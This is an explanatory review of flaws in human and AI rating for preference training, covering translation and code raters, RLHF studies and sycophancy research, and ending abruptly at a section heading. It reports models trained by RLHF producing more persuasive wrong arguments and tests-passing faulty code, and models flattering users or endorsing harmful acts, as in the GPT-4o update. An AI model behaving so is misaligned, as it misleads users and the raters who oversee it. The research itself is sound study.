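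A model trained to write predictably might also prefer predictable writing when used as an LLM judge. If developers then trained new models on its verdicts, each round could narrow the output further. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Copies from each stage of training both wrote and judged short stories.

Training made the writing more predictable. The trained models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per word fragment in one model family and 24 to 25% less in the other, as measured by a base model from the opposite family. But when the researchers asked which of two stories was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so the true increase could be larger, up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most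 in predictability.

These results make a feedback loop less likely, at least for small models that judge stories. They don't contradict the evidence of typicality bias in human raters, because the study measured how a judge's preferences changed with training, not whether people prefer familiar text. One of the judges already slightly preferred predictable stories before this training.

The wording of the question had a larger effect. When the researchers asked which was better, every judge could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. But every trained judge failed this check when asked which was more creative, and one preferred the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward originality could reward nonsense instead.

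## Correct work that raters cannot check

A rater who doubts the Monty Hall answer can confirm it with a table of three cases. A translation, a program or an answer about a long document takes far longer to check, and raters often lack the time or the skill. They have to judge the work by how it reads, which can favour a polished wrong answer over a plainer correct one. Researchers have measured such mistakes by comparing raters' verdicts with those of professionals or with an answer key.

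### Translations rated by crowd workers and professionals

WMT is a long-running competition that ranks machine translation systems by human raters' scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate entries from the 2020 competition again. The translators rated ten German translations (three by people) of a set of English news texts, and ten English translations (two by people) of a set of Chinese news texts.

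In the competition, raters scored each segment, roughly a sentence, from 0 to 100. For the Chinese–English entries, 115 crowd workers compared each version with a human translation, not with the Chinese original. For the English–German entries, researchers and translators compared each version with the English original.

For the new ratings, six professionals per language pair read whole documents without knowing who or what had translated them. They marked up to five errors in each segment, and each error added points:

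| Type of error | Points |
|---|---|
| Neutral (a matter of opinion) | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

Three professionals marked the errors in each segment, and the segment's score is the average of their totals, so lower is better. The researchers tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems.

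They also collected simpler ratings, from 0 to 6, from crowd workers and a second group of six professionals. Both groups used the same scale, so differences between their ratings mostly reflect who was rating. The table shows where each human translation ranked.

| Human translation | Competition | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
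| Chinese–English, first | Not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English, second | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German, first | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German, second | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The second Chinese–English human translation had come last in the competition, but the professionals who marked errors gave it 3.62 error points (lower is better), compared with 5.03 for the best machine. Chance may partly explain its last place, because the competition's raters had scored only some of the documents for each entry. But when crowd workers rated every segment from 0 to 6, they still put it behind five machines, though their averages for the ten versions ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11.

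The paraphrased German translation is the closest case to the unfamiliar answers discussed above. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues think its low ranking shows that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. But the crowd workers ranked it fifth, while the competition's researchers and translators ranked it last, so some knowledge of translation apparently doesn't prevent this mistake.

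### How good translations lost their lead

A good translation can lose because raters see faults in it that aren't there, or because they miss faults in its rivals. The 0-to-6 ratings suggest that the second problem was larger. In German, crowd workers scored the human translations 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the professionals did, but they scored the machine translations, which had the most errors, 1.2 to 1.5 points higher. The pattern was similar but weaker in the Chinese–English ratings.

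Many of the missed faults were probably errors of meaning. In the Chinese–English translations, the best machine lost 3.71 points for accuracy errors, while the two human translations lost about 2.6. For fluency errors, the same machine lost 1.31 points and the human translations about 0.9. Someone who judged only whether the English read well would have missed most of the difference between the machine and the human translations.

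Crowd ratings may have been more useful when machine translation was worse and its errors were easier to see. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. It also suggests that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that only the surrounding text reveals.

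The professionals' verdicts are still judgments, and some professionals were stricter than others. Their average scores differed from the overall mean by up to about 20% in German and 30% in English. The best reason to trust the ranking is that two separate groups, using different methods, mostly agreed on it. They agreed much less about individual segments, where the correlation between their scores was about 0.5. The weaker agreement on segments matters for preference training because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, not from averages over 2,000 segments.

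### Programming answers from ChatGPT and from people

Programmers can test an answer by running it, which should make wrong answers easier to catch. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. That rate is far out of date for current models, but the study's findings on how people judged the answers are still useful.

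Few of the errors were obvious. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately. Nearly half were logic errors, and 39% were misuses of existing functions or libraries. 54% of ChatGPT's wrong answers contained a misunderstanding of the question.

The researchers then gave 12 programmers 20 minutes each to work through up to eight questions. Each question came with a ChatGPT answer and a human one, in random order and the same format. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not consult ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. They averaged about five questions, so they had about two minutes per answer.

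Raters preferred the human answer 65% of the time and the ChatGPT answer 35%. They failed to notice the error in 39% of wrong answers. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

The last figure needs a baseline, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong. If participants saw all eight equally often, 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers in front of them were wrong, and choosing among them blindly would have given the same percentage. The figures also allow an estimate, which the paper doesn't report, of how often a correct human answer lost to a wrong one:

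0.348 × 0.773 / 0.625 ≈ 43%

The same calculation for ChatGPT's correct answers gives a win rate of 21%. The study had only 56 pairs of ratings, all from the same eight questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced the difference, and it doesn't show that programmers liked errors. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 43% win rate for wrong answers would run from about 27% to 59%. The better conclusion is that being correct did little to help a ChatGPT answer win, and that a correct human answer lost to a wrong ChatGPT answer in perhaps four comparisons out of ten.

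When the researchers asked participants why they had believed wrong answers, seven of the 12 mentioned logical, insightful explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it sounded human. Yet ten of the 12 also named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they were trying to reward correct answers but sometimes couldn't recognise them.

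The participants' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and they knew more than a typical rater would. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their general opinion of ChatGPT may have influenced their choices.

### Judging answers under a time limit

In a larger study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people judged two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. They paid raters for accuracy and compared their verdicts with an answer key.

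In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. For the new ratings, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 words and word fragments.

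In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a problem, and the solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For the programming task, they based the reward only on whether a solution passed the two easiest tests.

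On reading, raters' error rate rose from 40.8% before training to 48.2% after it with the general reward model, and from 42.9% to 58.5% with the task-specific one. On programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Raters also approved more answers, although the models were little or no more accurate. Error rates increased for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people.

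The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. Their arguments were more consistent and offered more convincing support, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to follow and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

### Flaws in the training

The cause of this change is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't reward correct answers directly. During training, the language model received only the start of each passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

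Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the human ratings. The original researchers told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything either.

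The criticism seriously weakens the study as evidence of what ordinary preference training does to a model. It weakens the evidence about raters less, because real people judged the answers against an independent key, regardless of how the models had learned to write them. But a model trained mostly on incomplete passages may produce unusually deceptive arguments, so the error rates after training may not apply to other models.

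### How often raters rejected correct answers

Wen and colleagues concentrate on wrong answers that raters accepted. Their figures also contain information about correct answers that raters rejected, but extracting it takes some algebra. As shares of all answers, let

- c be the correct answers
- a be the answers that raters approved
- e be the answers that raters misjudged
- r be the correct answers that raters rejected
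- w be the wrong answers that raters approved

Every misjudged answer belongs to one of the last two groups, so e = r + w. The approved answers are the correct ones, minus those that raters rejected, plus the wrong ones that raters approved, so a = c − r + w. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

r = (e − a + c) / 2

For reading with the general reward model, Wen and colleagues report that errors rose by 7.4 points, approval rose by 9.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The derived change in r is therefore

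(7.4 − 9.4 − 1.8) / 2 = −1.9 points

The same method shows that w rose by 9.3 points. Training increased the total error because raters accepted many more wrong answers and rejected only slightly fewer correct ones. The decrease is equivalent to about five of the 250 questions, too few to distinguish from no change.

Calculating the rejection rate itself, not just its change, requires an estimate of w. The study reports that raters approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, but it calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both times. These questions may have unusually tempting wrong answers, so the rates may not apply to all wrong answers. The two rates can't both hold for all wrong answers, because w would then have risen by about 12.5 points, not 9.3.

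Using one rate at a time gives a range for the share of correct answers that raters rejected. Before training, about 52% of answers were correct and 48% were wrong. If raters approved 46.7% of the wrong answers, those approvals (w) made up 22.4% of all answers. Subtracting this from the raters' error rate of 40.8% leaves 18.4% for the correct answers they rejected (r), so they rejected about 35% of correct answers. Working backwards from the 70.2% rate after training gives 29%.

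The table applies the same method to all three set-ups. The calculations for the last two rows hold accuracy constant during training, because Wen and colleagues say it barely changed. The starting accuracies in those rows, 52% for reading and 35% for programs, come from Chandna and colleagues.

| Set-up | Correct answers rejected before training (derived) | Correct answers rejected after training (derived) |
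|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 29–35% | 26–33% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 43–45% | 52–54% |
| Programs | 34–41% | 35–42% |

The ranges don't include sampling error, which is considerable. The two reading set-ups started from the same model, but their rates before training differ by about ten points, so the nine-point rise with the task-specific reward model could be partly chance.

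Some of these rejections did not mean that the rater thought the answer was wrong. Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted only 75% and 100% as approval. So r includes cases where a rater answered "not sure" about a correct answer.

Even so, in most of these estimates raters failed to approve roughly a third or more of correct answers, both before and after reinforcement learning. Even before the models became more persuasive, raters were failing to approve some correct answers because they were hard to check.

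Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when a model improves without becoming more convincing. They trained models directly on the answer key and had people rate their answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training rewarded the right choice regardless of how well the model argued for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". A developer who relied on these ratings would have missed much of the improvement.

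### What raters used in place of checking

The quicker signs raters used depended on the task. In translation, crowd workers probably relied on fluent wording that stayed close to the original. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study often trusted thorough explanations and a textbook style. Readers who had three minutes with a long passage trusted consistent arguments that seemed to be backed by evidence.

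The effect of length is less clear. ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones on average, but participants preferred the human answers overall. They rated the human answers as more concise and useful, and the two as about equally comprehensive. The sample of 56 pairs is too small to separate the effect of length from that of other features using statistical controls.

Clear, well-organised explanations made wrong Stack Overflow answers more convincing, but clear organisation made wrong programs easier to reject, because raters could follow the logic and find the fault. When raters couldn't follow a program, they depended on their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, so a program that fails only on difficult inputs will often pass.

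Raters also seem to have shared these shortcuts. Wen and colleagues found that raters' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. The verdicts were more strongly correlated, at 0.59, with whether a program passed the two easiest tests. If raters make the same mistakes because they run similar tests, collecting more votes won't remove those mistakes.

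None of these studies changed one feature of an answer while holding its correctness fixed, so their evidence about particular cues comes mostly from interviews, raters' comments and comparisons between outputs. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive wording provides stronger evidence because they varied the tone themselves.

### Whether expertise or more time helps

Raters' expertise made a large difference in translation. On the same 0-to-6 scale, crowd workers ranked one of the human translations below five machine systems, while professionals ranked it above all of them. Professionals who gave a single score ranked the systems in almost the same order as those who marked errors, so most of the improvement seems to come from using professionals, not from the scoring scheme. Marking errors separated systems of similar quality more clearly.

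The programming studies are less encouraging. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how familiar participants were with a topic and how often they overlooked wrong answers. The study had only 12 participants, who rated their own familiarity, so it could easily have missed a real link. But Wen and colleagues selected experienced programmers, trained them and paid them more for correct verdicts, and they still misjudged 31% of the programs a model wrote before reinforcement learning and 46% of those it wrote after.

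The tasks may explain the difference. A professional translator can compare a sentence with the original and see what is missing. A programmer has to imagine the inputs on which an unfamiliar program would fail, and even one experienced in Python may not manage that in ten minutes.

More time would probably help, but neither programming study varied it. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and more than nine of the ten minutes on programs, so the limits constrained them. The reading task's answer key came from people without a time limit, which suggests that careful readers can settle such questions together. On programs, however, raters made more mistakes on the trained model's work, even though they spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests for it. More time is unlikely to help much if raters use it to write more tests of the same simple kind.

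## Unwelcome truths about the user

A Reddit user asked whether they were wrong to deceive their girlfriend by pretending to be unemployed. GPT-4o replied that they weren't, and that the deception seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) quote this exchange in *ELEPHANT*, a test of how far models go to protect a user's self-image.

When people rate answers about their own quarrels, they know the facts better than most, but agreeing with a frank answer may mean accepting blame. Their difficulty differs from that of raters who lack the time or skill to check a program. No test or proof can establish who was at fault in a quarrel, so researchers usually use the judgment of uninvolved people as the standard.

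### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

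OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

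Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on user feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply leads by 0.5. At 50%, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. The flattering reply scores higher once feedback's share passes 40%, so several small changes in the same direction can reverse what training rewards even if none of them would do so alone.

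Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' impressions because the trial users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

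The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate flattery too highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial judged by similar ratings.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

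The episode is good evidence that users can approve of behaviour that the developer considers a failure. It is weaker evidence about what the thumbs data did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures separating their effects. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

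### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people, whose rate was 39%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed the user's action in 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

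The last figure covers only replies that took an explicit stance. A typical model took one in 1,432 of the 6,560, so it openly endorsed the act in roughly one reply in ten. The replies without a stance were neutral or helped without commenting on the act, which a user might also take as approval.

*ELEPHANT* tests whether models contradict Reddit's verdicts because they apply different moral standards. It uses 1,591 conflicts in which the community had cleared the writer. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, then gave both versions to the models. In 48% of conflicts, on average, the models told both people they weren't in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for Llama 3 8B. A consistent standard might clear both people in a minor misunderstanding, but probably not in nearly half of the conflicts where the community had picked a side.

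### How people rated replies that blamed them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows scores after an affirming reply minus scores after a critical one. Trust was scored from 0 to 7 and the other measures from 1 to 7.

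| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
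| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirming chatbot replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet people rated those replies as better and more trustworthy. When participants wrote to the person they were in conflict with, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as objective or honest, so apparently many did not think they were choosing flattery over frankness.

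The critical chatbot still did fairly well in the live chat. The affirming chatbot's average rating was 0.46 points higher, a lead of about 9%, which implies that the critical one averaged about 5 out of 7.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how often people would prefer the affirming chatbot in a direct comparison. The 95% confidence interval for its 0.46-point lead runs from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, given about 400 people in each group. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. This is close to the result in HH-RLHF, where needed corrections lost 58% of comparisons. But each participant talked to only one of the chatbots, and people who saw both replies side by side might choose differently.

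It's also unclear how many of the live-chat ratings were mistaken. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbots' instructions in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved well, and they were right to mark down a chatbot that condemned them. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of error because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

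### Tone or content

Raters can also mark down a critical reply because it is harsh. One Reddit commenter in ELEPHANT told someone who had spent almost two months asking another person out that this looked "desperate and creepy". The poster could accept the point and still reasonably prefer a kinder reply.

The experiments with imagined conflicts largely rule out style and tone as explanations for their own results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues took affirming replies by GPT-4o and had it write critical replies in the same style, using a Reddit commenter's arguments. They also made a version of every reply in the tone of a close friend. In the first experiment, participants rated the affirming replies higher for quality than the critical ones. The friendly tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends.

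The second experiment used only the neutral style and varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but they preferred affirming replies from either source.

The live chat experiment did not hold tone constant. Both chatbots generated their own replies, and the one instructed to call the user's actions unacceptable may have been harsher. This was also the only experiment in which participants received replies about their own conduct. In the tone-controlled experiments, they judged replies about someone else's. None of the three experiments combined a real personal stake, matched tone and an independent verdict on who was wrong.

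These experiments also didn't include a neutral reply, partly because participants often took neutrality as approval, so they can't show whether people were drawn to affirmation or put off by criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers some evidence that people are drawn to affirmation. When participants could choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

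*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a less extreme contrast that future studies of ratings could use. It compares an ordinary chatbot with one that has the same instructions but is also encouraged to make participants feel confident about the choice they are leaning towards. Ratings of the two would show how much extra affirmation adds to the appeal of a normal reply.

### Support and flattery in preference data

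ELEPHANT also compares preferred and rejected replies in four preference datasets. It uses reply pairs for 1,445 advice questions from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave indirect guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

| Share of replies | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
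|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Gave indirect guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant but small. If the labels of the two replies in each pair were independent, a validating advice reply would beat a non-validating one about 55% of the time. The comparison doesn't adjust for length, and a longer reply has more room for a sympathetic sentence. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, so not all of the advice data reflects human choices.

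The preference for indirect guidance is consistent with the penalty on hedges, because guidance can be indirect without expressing doubt about a fact, as in "you might want to talk to her first."

More importantly, the comparison doesn't separate deserved support from flattery. In one of ELEPHANT's examples, a mother asks how to be more confident when making friends. A reply that first reassures her that her feelings are normal counts as validating, but a rater who likes the reassurance hasn't made an obvious mistake. If two replies contain equally frank criticism, a rater can also reasonably pick the one that acknowledges the user's feelings.

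A sycophancy test that counts warmth against a reply can pass replies that are too cold. *FIGS* (2026), a rival to ELEPHANT, had GPT-5.6-Luna write cold replies that would minimise all three ELEPHANT scores. The replies passed ELEPHANT and FIGS's own sycophancy check, but most failed a separate check for whether they gave the user an appropriate degree of validation. Similarly, when ELEPHANT's researchers instructed models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped protecting the user's self-image altogether, even where some support was appropriate.

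Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who consider whether agreement is warranted, found that raters' preference for it varied between datasets. For claims about the user's own actions or work that nobody could verify, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena, but −1.5 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's raters also leaned against agreement with people's unsupported claims about themselves, by 7.7 points. In Chatbot Arena, the gap grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, where bad advice could do the most harm. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points as the stakes rose.

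Human ratings may not be the main reason models flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied ELEPHANT's measures to three open model families at each stage of training. Training on example answers raised the average flattery score by 27 to 35 points. The preference training that followed lowered it by 2.4 points in one family and 0.8 in another, and raised it by 4.0 in the third. These results seriously challenge the idea that raters taught these models to flatter. They don't rule out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o, because none of the three families was trained on ratings from a popular chatbot's users.

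### Approval now and regret later

A rating collected at the end of a conversation can't reflect what happens when the user later acts on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such consequences in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool that summarises conversations without showing researchers the users' messages.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

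The share of thumbs-up ratings was much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had already acted in ways they regretted. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Asking for a second rating later would therefore help with some mistakes but could miss people who never discover that the model misled them.

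The study compares different conversations, so it doesn't show the same person approving of a reply and later regretting it. It can detect regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, and people who rate their chats may differ from those who don't. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and there is no record of how users would have rated a franker reply.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of ChatGPT users' posts, reports that some users lost motivation and questioned their work after realising their confidence rested on flattery. Others continued to value the support, and some used ChatGPT as an accessible substitute for therapy. The posts show that both reactions occur, but not how common they are.

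Harm can also go unnoticed because it appears elsewhere in a person's life. In the study that let participants choose between three chatbots, people assigned to the sycophantic one reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was 0.13. A user could sincerely give every conversation a thumbs-up and never connect the chatbot with their growing dissatisfaction with friends.

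Training on human ratings doesn't always reproduce users' immediate preferences. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that would take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and had the reward model pick the best. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't much change how often it picked one of this kind, so it did little to reinforce or counter users' apparent preference for them.

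## What preference training removes

Most of the reward gaps estimated so far are small. Under the reward formula, a kind of answer that scores 0.3 or 0.4 lower than the alternative still wins about two comparisons in five. But a trained model may almost stop giving it, because training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely rather than reproducing the proportions in the raters' votes. Stronger training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely still.

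### How a small gap grows

Suppose a model gives answer y with probability π(y) before training and p(y) after it. Training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

Here β measures *optimisation pressure*. It is one divided by the β in the earlier formulas, so a higher value now means stronger training.

To find the best p, define a candidate

q(y) = π(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

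where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(q(y)/π(y)) + ln Z]

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × (distance of p from q)

The first term does not depend on the model, and the distance is never negative, so the best choice is p = q. Fully successful training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

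In the earlier example, the correct answer won 40 of 100 comparisons, and its reward was 0.41 lower than the wrong answer's. Each unit of β multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the correct answer by 40/60. The table shows how often the model would give the correct answer.

| Correct answer's share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 86% | 54% | 13% |
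| 99% | 98.5% | 93% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

Suppose 40% of the raters' votes are for the correct answer. A model that starts out giving that answer half the time gives it 40% of the time after training at a β of 1, and less than 2% of the time after training at a β of 10. A model that starts at 99% loses only half a percentage point at a β of 1, but 36 points at a β of 10.

Rejection sampling can amplify a gap even faster, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a model generates ten answers, each with an even chance of being correct, and the wrong ones always score higher, whether by 0.01 or 0.41. The top-scoring answer is correct only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

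### When agreement becomes more common

Most prompts have many possible answers with a wide range of scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such scores makes an unwanted behaviour more common. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

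Among the answers the starting model would give, the covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take this form:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is now the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among them, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time, which is why weak pressure barely changes a model that already gives one kind of answer almost every time.

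When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. Whether agreement increases or decreases then depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, agreement increases.

Under stronger training pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the effect on agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so weak training reduces agreement. A developer who checked only average rewards would expect the same at a β of 1. But m₁ is then 15.7 for agreeing answers and m₀ is 2.7 for corrections, so agreement rises from 50% to 85%.

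### Why a majority of votes doesn't settle the direction

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward formula fits the votes exactly, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one. Because log-odds give heavy weight to near-certain losses, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward.

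For example, suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are

0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09

So the average reward favours correction, and weak training would reduce agreement. The earlier estimate that needed corrections trail agreeing replies by 0.32 has the same problem, because it was calculated from an overall loss rate of 58% as if the gap were the same in every pair. If a few of the agreeing replies were bad enough to lose almost every time, the true gap would be smaller.

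The reward formula may also not fit the votes exactly. Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of this error. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, average log-odds of 0.32 guarantee a positive gap only when the reward model's predicted win rates are off by less than about 3 percentage points on average.

### A test with 128 answers per prompt

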